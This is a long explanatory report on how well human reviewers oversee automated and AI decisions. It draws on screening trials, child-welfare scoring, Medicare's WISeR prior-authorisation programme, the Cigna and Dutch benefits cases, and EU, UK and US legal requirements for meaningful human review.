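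Both formulas start with the cases that the person and the AI both get right. The other terms cover disagreements, which a second person settles in the first method and the original person settles in the second.

Suppose caseworkers get 75% of referred claims right alone and the system gets 60% right. With t at 34% and f at 20%, as in the datasets, advice gives an accuracy of 74%, slightly worse than using no AI. Independent judgements give 79%, but they require a second caseworker for 45% of claims, which adds £22.50 to the average cost per claim if a review costs £50. Compared with advice, each error avoided costs about £480.

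The formula assumes people and the AI make unrelated mistakes, but cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so the real benefit would probably be smaller. In the datasets, second reviewers agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

Independent judgements were 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. They came out ahead because the AI was right 77% of the time. If it were right only 60% of the time and these differences stayed the same, the advantage would be:

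0.6 × 10.4 − 0.4 × 11.9 = 1.5 points

At that rate, the office would pay about £1,500 to avoid each error, more than the £1,000 a wrong approval costs in the earlier examples. The method therefore looks more useful for ordinary cases that people check than for cases the system refers because it is unsure.

The choice of second reviewer also matters a lot. Less accurate people did 17 points better with a strong second reviewer than with AI advice, but about a point worse with a weak one. An office that uses this method should save its best caseworkers for the disagreements.

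### A written reason for agreeing

Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests that caseworkers may catch fewer errors if they have to do extra writing only when they disagree with the AI. Requiring a written reason whether they agree or disagree would remove this difference in effort.

None of the experiments described here tested this, so its effect on the catch rate is unknown. If each reason takes two minutes to write, writing reasons for 200 claims a month would take nearly seven hours. Caseworkers might also start pasting in the same sentence, such as "I have reviewed the file and agree", which would be as uninformative as a vacuous referral.

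A better requirement is that the caseworker name the fact that settles the case and the document that proves it. For the claim with the missing wages, the reason might be "The employer's letter of 3 June confirms unpaid leave in April and May." A caseworker can't write that without opening the letter, and a supervisor can check it in seconds. If the office asks for the reason before showing the recommendation, the caseworker can't copy the system's reasoning.

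### When to show the answer

Showing the reviewer the AI's answer makes most sense when the AI is clearly better at the task. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing, so a second opinion from them was of little use. The AI was right 87% of the time, and people would have done better by accepting far more of its advice.

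Showing the reviewer an answer can also help when the answer takes much longer to find than to check. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the two suggestions raised individual accuracy on questions about long stories from 35% to 54%, apparently because they gave people something specific to look for. The experiment included only 16 such questions, but the students who reviewed court files also benefited most when the assistant found a fact buried in many pages.

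Finally, *Why not both?* (2023) found that people benefited from an AI's help mainly when they were unsure and the AI was confident. If a system refers a claim because of low confidence, the second condition isn't met. But systems also refer claims for other reasons, and the best screen depends on the reason:

| Why the system referred the claim | What the caseworker should see first | When to show the system's answer |
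|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The facts in doubt, with links to the documents | Only if a trial on similar claims shows that it helps |
| A rule, such as one for staff claims | The rule and the full file | After she records her own decision |
| A missing document | What is missing and what the office has already tried | Not before the document arrives, and then only after a fresh assessment |
| A proposed refusal | The alleged ground for refusal and the evidence on both sides | From the start, because she has to test the ground |
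| Random audit | The file as it would normally arrive | After she records her own decision |

To test the low-confidence screen, the office could show the system's answer on a random half of claims and compare caseworkers' decisions in both halves with the correct outcomes. It should count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately, since hiding the AI's scores from clinicians reduced one kind of error but not the other. If caseworkers are right about 60% of the time, reliably detecting a three-point difference takes roughly 4,000 claims in each half, or more than three years of referrals for an office that gets 200 a month. A small office could pool its results with others or have several caseworkers review the same set of past claims. Until the office has results, it should hide the system's answer on low-confidence claims and show the evidence.

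## What do the records of deployed systems show?

Unlike most claims offices, breast screening programmes see enough cases to run trials with thousands of them. They also eventually learn which women had cancer, so they can check whether their decisions were right. In most other fields, the records show how many cases a system approved or refused, but not how many of those decisions were right.

### Breast screening in Germany

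In Germany, two radiologists independently read every screening mammogram (breast X-ray). If either sees something suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the scan and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of an AI system at 12 screening sites.

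The system labelled the scans it classified as clearly normal and left the uncertain ones unlabelled, so radiologists read those as usual. For scans it classified as highly suspicious, it did not show its result until the radiologist had recorded her own assessment. If she had marked such a scan as normal, an alert showed her the suspicious area, and she could change her assessment or keep it.

None of this was an automatic decision, because radiologists still read the scans labelled normal. The alerts followed the human-first workflow described earlier.

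The study covered 463,094 women, and radiologists used the AI for 260,739 of them. The results were:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% |

Radiologists with AI found more cancers without recalling more women. The alert appeared for 3,959 women, and radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them. The sites recalled 541 of those 1,077 women, and 204 had cancer. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI, which is most of the difference in detection rates between women screened with and without AI. But the second radiologist might have spotted some of these cancers without an alert.

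Radiologists also recalled some women whose scans the system had labelled normal, and 20 of these women had cancer. The programme would have missed these cancers if the system had cleared the women automatically.

The study has two main weaknesses. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of scans may have differed in ways that the researchers' statistical adjustments didn't account for. The published results also left out cancers that doctors found between screenings. Radiologists rejected nearly three-quarters of the alerts, and without data on those later cancers, nobody can tell how many of the rejected alerts were for women who had cancer.

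### A randomised trial in Sweden

Sweden's MASAI trial addressed both problems. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI and counted the cancers diagnosed over the next two years.

The AI gave each woman's scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. A person always made the decision. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan.

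Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. The radiologists using AI also recalled slightly more women, 2.1% compared with 1.9%.

Detecting more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. It matters more whether screening missed fewer cancers in the AI group. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI-supported screening was not clearly worse, and it did.

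Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both. Even with AI, about one in five cancers were found only after a clear screening result. Some of these may have been invisible on the original scan, so they weren't necessarily all errors.

Researchers could evaluate these systems because a biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and later diagnoses reveal some of the cancers that screening missed. Both studies also had a comparison group. In PRAIM, the software recorded the radiologist's opinion before the alert and her decision afterwards, so the researchers could count how often an alert changed her mind and check what further tests found. A benefits office could record the same sequence, but it would have to carry out extra investigations to learn which decisions were right.

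### Wrong scores in child-welfare screening

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016, a tool has used county records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The county investigates reports with the highest scores by default, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

For a time, a fault made the software miscalculate some of the inputs to its scores, so workers saw some scores that were too high and others that were too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out the correct scores so they could test whether workers had simply followed the wrong ones.

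The tool influenced workers' decisions, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is encouraging because the workers were making real decisions and didn't know the tool was faulty.

The workers also had information that the score left out. They had heard the caller's allegations and could look at the family's records themselves. A worker who reads that a family has no history with the county has good reason to doubt a score of 19. This extra information may be why the workers did better than many participants in the laboratory experiments described earlier, who often had little information besides the case and the AI's answer.

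The study doesn't show how often workers catch the tool's mistakes, though. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have shown, whether or not the child was in danger. A correctly calculated score can also be a bad prediction, and the researchers couldn't use the fault to test whether workers noticed bad predictions of that kind.

In a later study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose reports the county investigated. With workers deciding, the gap was 9 points. Workers told the researchers that they considered each family's whole situation and tried to make up for the tool's limitations. However, the smaller gap doesn't prove that the individual decisions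 were better.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed workers. The workers knew little about how the tool calculated its scores, so they tried to work it out from the cases they saw. They also felt pressure from the organisation not to disagree with the tool too often. A supervisor who wants to know whether workers are exercising judgement could therefore discourage them from doing so by treating every override as a problem.

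### How Medicare's WISeR programme works

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Under traditional Medicare, doctors rarely needed permission before treating a patient. That changed in January 2026 for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, when Medicare began a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. The services include steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds.

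*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the US Government Accountability Office, explains that a doctor can request approval in advance or treat the patient first. If she treats first, Medicare holds the payment until a review is complete. One private company per state carries out both kinds of review using AI or similar technology.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, wants the software to approve requests by itself wherever possible. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* calls these "auto-approvals" and requires a licensed clinician to confirm that a request fails Medicare's coverage rules before it is refused. Canada's visa triage has the same asymmetric design.

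Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company should normally decide within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. A refusal letter must explain the decision in detail. The doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. She can also provide the treatment, submit a claim, and appeal when Medicare refuses to pay.

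Some requests end unapproved without a clinician considering whether the patient needs the treatment. The company can dismiss a request that is outside the programme or lacks required details, such as a valid Medicare number. If a doctor treats the patient first and doesn't send the medical records within 45 days of the company's request, Medicare refuses the claim. The guide doesn't mention a clinician at that step.

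Dismissals are common in at least one state. In August, *CMS WISeR Program* (Innovaccer and Ohio State Medical Association, 2026) reported that Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, had logged 45,000 cases since May and was dismissing about 22% of them. It was also approving about 80%. Together these exceed 100%, so the 80% must be a share of a smaller group, presumably the cases it had decided. Many dismissals were probably correct, but the refusal rate doesn't count doctors who had to start again because a case was dismissed.

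### Delays and refusals

Much of the public evidence comes from programme records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September 2026. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced more than 800 further pages in October.

According to EFF, internal reports from the first few months show that companies took longer than 72 hours to answer a significant number of requests. One request went unanswered for 83 days. EFF also reports that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

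The October release includes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, an article for Newsweek, describes the letters and the replies:

| Company and state | Problem that CMS raised | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and had fixed most of the causes |
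| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | The problems were technical and didn't affect clinical review |
| Virtix, Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of refusals raised questions | None in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal wasn't working by an extended deadline | None in the release |

CMS later took further action over Virtix's delays. Healthcare Dive reported in June that, according to Suzan DelBene, a member of Congress, CMS had ordered the company to submit a plan to correct the delays. Virtix denied receiving such an order, but *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a September note from the law firm Parker Poe, confirms that CMS had required the plan.

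The delays don't show that clinicians were slow to review requests. The backlog that CMS identified at Genzeon was in decision letters, though a patient in pain still has to wait for the letter. Doctors also need a tracking number to submit a claim, and Medicare's contractors can take 24 to 36 hours to create one. Healthcare Dive reported that lawmakers suspected the official turnaround times left out this wait.

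Patients and doctors described harm. Staff at medical practices in Ohio wrote, in forms that EFF published, of patients crying in pain while they waited. Hanson cites a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, which found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be complete in about two weeks. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma farmer who spent ten hours on the road to get one injection because he hadn't known he needed approval. But Hanson notes that the CMS letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed.

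The refusal figures are also hard to interpret. CMS chose these services because it believes they are prone to waste and fraud, so a high refusal rate could mean that the reviews work. It could also mean that clinicians are refusing good requests or that doctors don't yet know which documents to send. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that the first study of the programme found that use of the services fell, but couldn't determine whether patients had needed the treatment they went without.

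### A plan to approve everything

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software wasn't finished or fully tested. According to EFF's account of the records, the company blamed changing requirements and a lack of time. It said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready, and that CMS had left it no other option by refusing to delay the launch. Some features were still unfinished in April.

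The plan would have protected patients from wrong refusals. But a company that approves every request sends no doubtful cases to a clinician, so no human review takes place. CMS would have saved nothing on those requests, and treatments that endangered patients would also have been approved.

Automatic approval doesn't guarantee a fast answer either, because a faulty portal can delay an approval as easily as a refusal. The complaints from Ohio about long waits date from March, but the records EFF describes don't show whether Innovaccer was still approving everything then.

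### What the companies earn

The companies earn money only from refusals. To calculate a payment, CMS starts with the average cost of the treatment in the area and reduces it to account for the share of such claims that Medicare already refused before the programme. It takes 25% of the rest, then multiplies that by 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's quality score.

Suppose a treatment costs $1,000 and Medicare previously refused 10% of claims for it. A refusal then earns the company 0.25 × $900 = $225, or $202.50 if its quality score is in the lowest band. EFF argues that this rewards companies for refusing care. GAO notes that the contractors who normally review Medicare claims are reimbursed for their costs, so they gain nothing from a refusal.

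CMS replies that the design discourages wrong refusals. According to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company gets nothing for a refusal that is overturned on resubmission or appeal, and must itself pay for every further review. The company receives at most one payment per patient for each treatment. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the programme.

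These rules help only if enough doctors challenge wrong refusals. Suppose each review by a clinician costs the company $50, and let q be the share of wrong refusals that a doctor gets overturned with one resubmission. Compared with an automatic approval that costs nothing, the company's average gain from a wrong refusal is:

(1 − q) × $225 − $50 − q × $50

This is positive if q is below about 64%. If only half of wrong refusals are overturned, each wrong refusal earns the company $37.50 on average.

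A poor quality score carries a modest penalty. A company with 10,000 paid refusals at $225 each would earn $2.25 million with a good score and $225,000 less with the worst one. About 1,100 extra refusals that nobody overturned would make up the difference. Losing the contract would be a much bigger deterrent, but its strength depends on how many decisions CMS audits and how reliably the audits find errors.

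None of this proves that a company has refused a request in order to make money. The companies' clinicians may know nothing about the payments, and doctors who bill Medicare have a financial interest in providing more treatment. But a reviewer who works for a company that profits from refusals is a weaker safeguard than one whose employer gains nothing either way.

### How often did clinicians overrule the AI?

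The released records don't show how often clinicians reversed the AI. To find out, CMS would have to compare what the AI proposed in each case with what the clinician decided. EFF notes that little is known about the companies' AI systems, so it isn't clear whether clinicians see a proposed refusal or just a file that the software didn't approve. Innovaccer's slides mention using AI to find information in medical records, which could mean that its clinicians see the evidence without a proposed decision.

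The closest figure to a reversal rate comes from a Washington Post report cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. According to the report, about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first, and 84% after a physician had reviewed the initial refusals. If both figures are shares of all requests, physicians approved 22 of every 38 requests initially refused, or 58%.

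Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the same figures, but its wording could mean that people approved 84% of the requests the AI had refused. The final approval rate would then be about 94%. That doesn't fit well with EFF's complaint, which the law firm also summarises, that the approval rate in Texas fell far short of the roughly 92% in private Medicare plans.

The 58% suggests that a first refusal in Texas was often not the right final answer, which matters if some doctors don't try again. But even this figure can't be read as the share of AI errors that physicians corrected. The physicians may have seen documents that were missing the first time, or a first clinician may have made the initial refusals. If the software only passes on whatever it can't approve, the physicians weren't overruling it.

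Some patients allege that there was no human review. BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* describes a man who learned after a third refusal that AI had made the decision. The company broke CMS's rules if no clinician reviewed the decision, but a patient can't see that step, so his account doesn't settle whether one did. In Word & Brown's *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, a manager at an Oklahoma radiology practice complains that reviewers ask for images that are already in the file, which would mean that some missing-information prompts are mistaken.

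Lawmakers have asked for some of the missing figures. In a June letter (Rep. DelBene's office, 2026), they asked what share of refusals clinicians overturned after discussing them with the patient's doctor, and when CMS will publish its first audit. That figure would help, but it would cover only the refusals that a doctor had challenged.

### Where WISeR stands now

The programme is still running. In May, GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice establishing it to Congress before it took effect, rejecting the health department's argument that the notice was only guidance. That finding allowed a vote on repealing the notice, but the Senate defeated the repeal in July, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

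Hanson reports that a House committee approved a ban on funding the programme, but the bill stalled. Temporary funding keeps the programme going until 11 December 2026, and lawmakers could try to add a ban to the next spending bill. Unless Congress bans the funding, CMS plans to continue the programme until the end of 2031 and may add more states and services.

### Cigna and the Dutch childcare benefits system

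An earlier dispute in the United States concerned how little time human review can take. ProPublica (2023) examined internal records of the health insurer Cigna in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor, who could refuse many at once.

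ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor cannot open a patient's file in that time, let alone judge whether the patient needed a test. ProPublica also reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

Cigna disputed the report. It said that the software was simple sorting technology, not AI, that it helped to pay doctors faster, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. Patients have since sued the company. The short review times come from journalists' reading of company documents, and the claim that Cigna broke the law is an allegation. Neither the review times nor the allegation shows how many of the refusals were wrong.

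In the Netherlands, the tax authority used software from 2013 to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error or fraud. Officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no information about why an application had a high score, so they knew only that the software had rated it as high-risk.

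In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality, including as a factor in the risk scores. Amnesty argues that officials also had an incentive to recover as much money as possible, because the fraud team had to justify its cost.

The authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay years of benefits, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The software was only part of the cause. A parliamentary inquiry also blamed harsh laws, under which a family could lose its entire benefit over a small mistake, and the officials and courts that enforced them. Many families came under suspicion through other fraud investigations. Showing officials better reasons for the software's scores would therefore have helped only some families, and an official who understood a score would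 still have had to apply the harsh rules.

### How the cases compare

| | How anyone learns whether a decision was right | Reviewer's time | Incentives | Reasons the reviewer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening (PRAIM and MASAI) | Biopsies and cancers found later | Enough to read each scan | No known reward for either answer | The suspicious area, marked on the scan |
| Child-welfare screening | Partly, from later reports and removals | Enough to hear the call and check records | Pressure not to override too often | A score, with little explanation |
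| WISeR | Resubmissions, appeals and unpublished audits | Not public | The company earns money only from refusals | Not public |
| Cigna | Mainly appeals, which it expected to be rare | 1.2 seconds on average, according to ProPublica | The insurer saves money on refusals | A mismatch between diagnosis and procedure |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Objections from parents | Not known | Pressure to recover money, according to Amnesty | None |

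The type of feedback affects which errors an organisation can find. Appeals reveal only wrong refusals, and only if the person has the time and knowledge to appeal. Wrong approvals rarely produce a complaint. The MASAI trial followed up all the women, including those the radiologists had cleared, so it could count missed cancers as well as false alarms.

Review time is easier to measure but can mislead. A few seconds is clearly too short to read a medical file, so very short reviews are strong evidence of a problem, but longer ones don't prove that the reviewer thought about the case. WISeR's three-day limit applies to the whole process, so a request could wait in a queue for nearly all of that time and then be reviewed by a clinician for only a few seconds.

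Reviewers most need an explanation of the score when they have no other way to judge the case. Allegheny's call workers received little explanation, but they could compare the scores with what the caller had said. The Dutch officials had a high score, an application and a duty to look for fraud. An official in that position may keep looking until she finds something, and under the Dutch rules even a missing signature could be enough.

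## What does the law require of human review?

Many laws now require a person to review certain automated decisions, or give applicants extra rights if nobody does. They differ in when a person must be involved, what she must be able to do, and who must show that she did it:

| Rule | When a person must be involved | What she must be able to do | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (Article 22) | Before a significant decision, or afterwards on request if an exception applies | Not defined, but guidance rules out rubber-stamping | The organisation that decides |
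| EU AI Act (Articles 14 and 26), from December 2027 at the earliest | While a high-risk system is in use | Understand, override and stop the system | The developer for the design, the user organisation for the reviewers |
| UK data protection law | Before a significant decision, or afterwards on request | Weigh the evidence and change the outcome | The organisation that decides |
| California's privacy regulations | Before a significant decision, if the business wants to avoid the rules on automated decisions | Interpret the output, weigh other information and change the outcome | The business |
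| Georgia's health insurance law, from January 2027 | Before an insurer refuses cover | Review the case, with a clinician whose judgement AI can't replace | The insurer or its review company |

None of these rules sets a minimum catch rate.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

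The three exceptions are when an automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it, and when she has explicitly consented. Even then, she must be able to give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve whatever the software proposes. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved.

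A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that had asked for the ruling, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

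The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender usually couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The court also said that Article 22, although worded as a right, works as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. It added that the organisation must be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully.

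### When reviewers routinely confirm

Suppose a housing office's system refers 200 claims to caseworkers with a recommendation to refuse, and the caseworkers refuse 196 of them. A claimant could argue in two ways that the office refused her claim automatically.

Someone challenging a decision could argue that the human review was an empty formality. In 2019, when the GDPR still applied in the UK, the ICO wrote that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because a person has "rubber-stamped" it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) adds that, under British and EU guidance, reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendations.

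She could instead rely on SCHUFA and argue that the recommendation was the decision, because caseworkers drew strongly on it. This argument is less certain because SCHUFA involved two companies, and part of the court's reasoning was that neither would otherwise have had to explain the score. A housing office that runs its own system has no second organisation to which it could shift that responsibility. The judgment also relied on a factual finding about how banks used the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so a claimant would need similar evidence about the caseworkers.

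The 98% agreement rate would help her with both arguments, but it wouldn't prove that the caseworkers were careless, because nearly all the recommendations may have been right.

Accuracy might not protect the office, however. The court considered how much lenders relied on the score, not how often the score was right. An accurate system could therefore count as the decision-maker just because reviewers rarely have reason to disagree with it. The office would then need one of the three exceptions, most likely a law that authorises automated decisions.

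The office would have a better defence if it could show that caseworkers opened the documents, obtained facts the system didn't have, and changed recommendations that were wrong. The office would be safer still if caseworkers decided referred claims from scratch, without seeing a recommendation.

The referral itself might also be open to legal challenge. The court reads "decision" broadly, so a claimant who went months without support might argue that the referral was a decision that significantly affected her, a question SCHUFA doesn't settle.

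### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives the legal basis as Article 22 of the GDPR and the regulation's rules on informing people. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls the fine the second-largest ever under European privacy law.

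According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's software could automatically suspend drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings. Persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority's deputy chair said a person should have reviewed these decisions first. An appeal after the suspension would not have met that standard.

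The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events from 2018 to 2022, so the penalty came at least three and a half years after those events. Uber said it would appeal. The case is simpler than one about people routinely confirming a computer's decisions, because the regulator's main objection was that the computer had decided by itself.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

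Article 14 also mentions automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on a system's output. But it requires only that the developer enable reviewers to "remain aware" of it. A developer might argue that a warning in the manual is enough, even though wrong advice misled doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. A regulator could reply that people can't oversee a system "effectively" if they miss most of its errors.

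The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most harm.

The organisation that uses a high-risk system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If it uses the system to make decisions about people, or to help a human make them, it must tell those people that it is doing so.

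*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart won't prove that anyone oversees the system. The organisation needs to name a reviewer, define her powers, specify what triggers her involvement, set a route for passing problems on, and record what happened. Most of these details also belong in a complete definition of a referral.

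These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

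A system that is on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers new copies of the same design, so a lender could buy a credit-scoring system in 2029 and not have to comply if the developer first sold it before December 2027 and hasn't significantly changed it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

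The same regulation weakened a duty already in force to make sure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now take steps to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK's version of the GDPR, under which a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The act added the same test to *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a part of UK law on police and other law-enforcement data.

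In its draft guidance, the ICO says that for human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should consider the data behind the decision, understand the system's logic and limitations, and have the authority to change the outcome. She has to do this in every case, before the decision takes effect. The organisation should record how she was involved.

In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late. A manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning, so the warning isn't an automated decision. Designing the system or typing in the data wouldn't count as human involvement.

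A good job title isn't enough to pass this test. The Dutch officials who saw a high risk score without reasons for it would probably have failed, because they couldn't have understood how the system reached the score. A caseworker might also fail if the office gave her two minutes per claim and she never opened the bank statements.

Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. The ICO describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. The office may usually decide automatically, but it must tell the claimant about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

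The rules cover approvals as well as refusals, since the ICO lists both as decisions with legal effects. An office whose software approves claims automatically and sends every possible refusal to a person would therefore still need the safeguards for automated decisions.

The details could change. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will inform a legally required code of practice. That code was apparently still in preparation in November, when Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) included an article on what to expect from it.

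Compliance is also uneven. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's view that recruiters need more safeguards than they appear to have.

### California, health insurers and banks

California's privacy regulations, adopted in 2025, set a similar test for businesses that make significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the rules on automated decisions don't apply. Otherwise, the business must take extra steps, such as telling people about the technology.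 Businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

Several US states have separate laws for health insurance. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) summarises a law firm's review, which found that four more states had passed laws or broad restrictions between April and July. The laws increasingly let insurers use AI to process treatment requests, but bar it from making the final decision on medical necessity without meaningful human oversight.

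Georgia's Senate Bill 444, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets insurers use AI in decisions. But AI can't issue a refusal until a qualified person has carried out a review involving a "clinical peer", broadly a clinician with relevant expertise. AI can't override that clinician's judgement. Iowa has allowed AI in the approval process since July 2026, also with restrictions.

Medicare's WISeR programme has a similar rule, but it hasn't protected patients from delays or dismissed requests. Georgia's law also doesn't require insurers to tell patients or doctors that they used AI, so a patient may not know there is anything to question.

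Under US guidance, regulators have for years expected banks to test their models and keep records of who approved them. Akhtyamov notes that the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators revised this guidance on 17 April 2026, and that the new version does not cover generative or agentic AI.

The guidance can therefore apply to a statistical formula that scores loan applications, but not to an AI agent that reads the same applications and recommends refusals. Lending laws still apply to the agent's recommendations, but the guidance no longer gives bank examiners a ready-made list of tests and approvals to ask for, even though a language model may be harder to check than a formula.

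### Green's objection

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that rules like these can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't do the oversight the policies expect of them, so the policies make flawed systems look legitimate. A government can adopt a questionable algorithm, cite human review as a safeguard, and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

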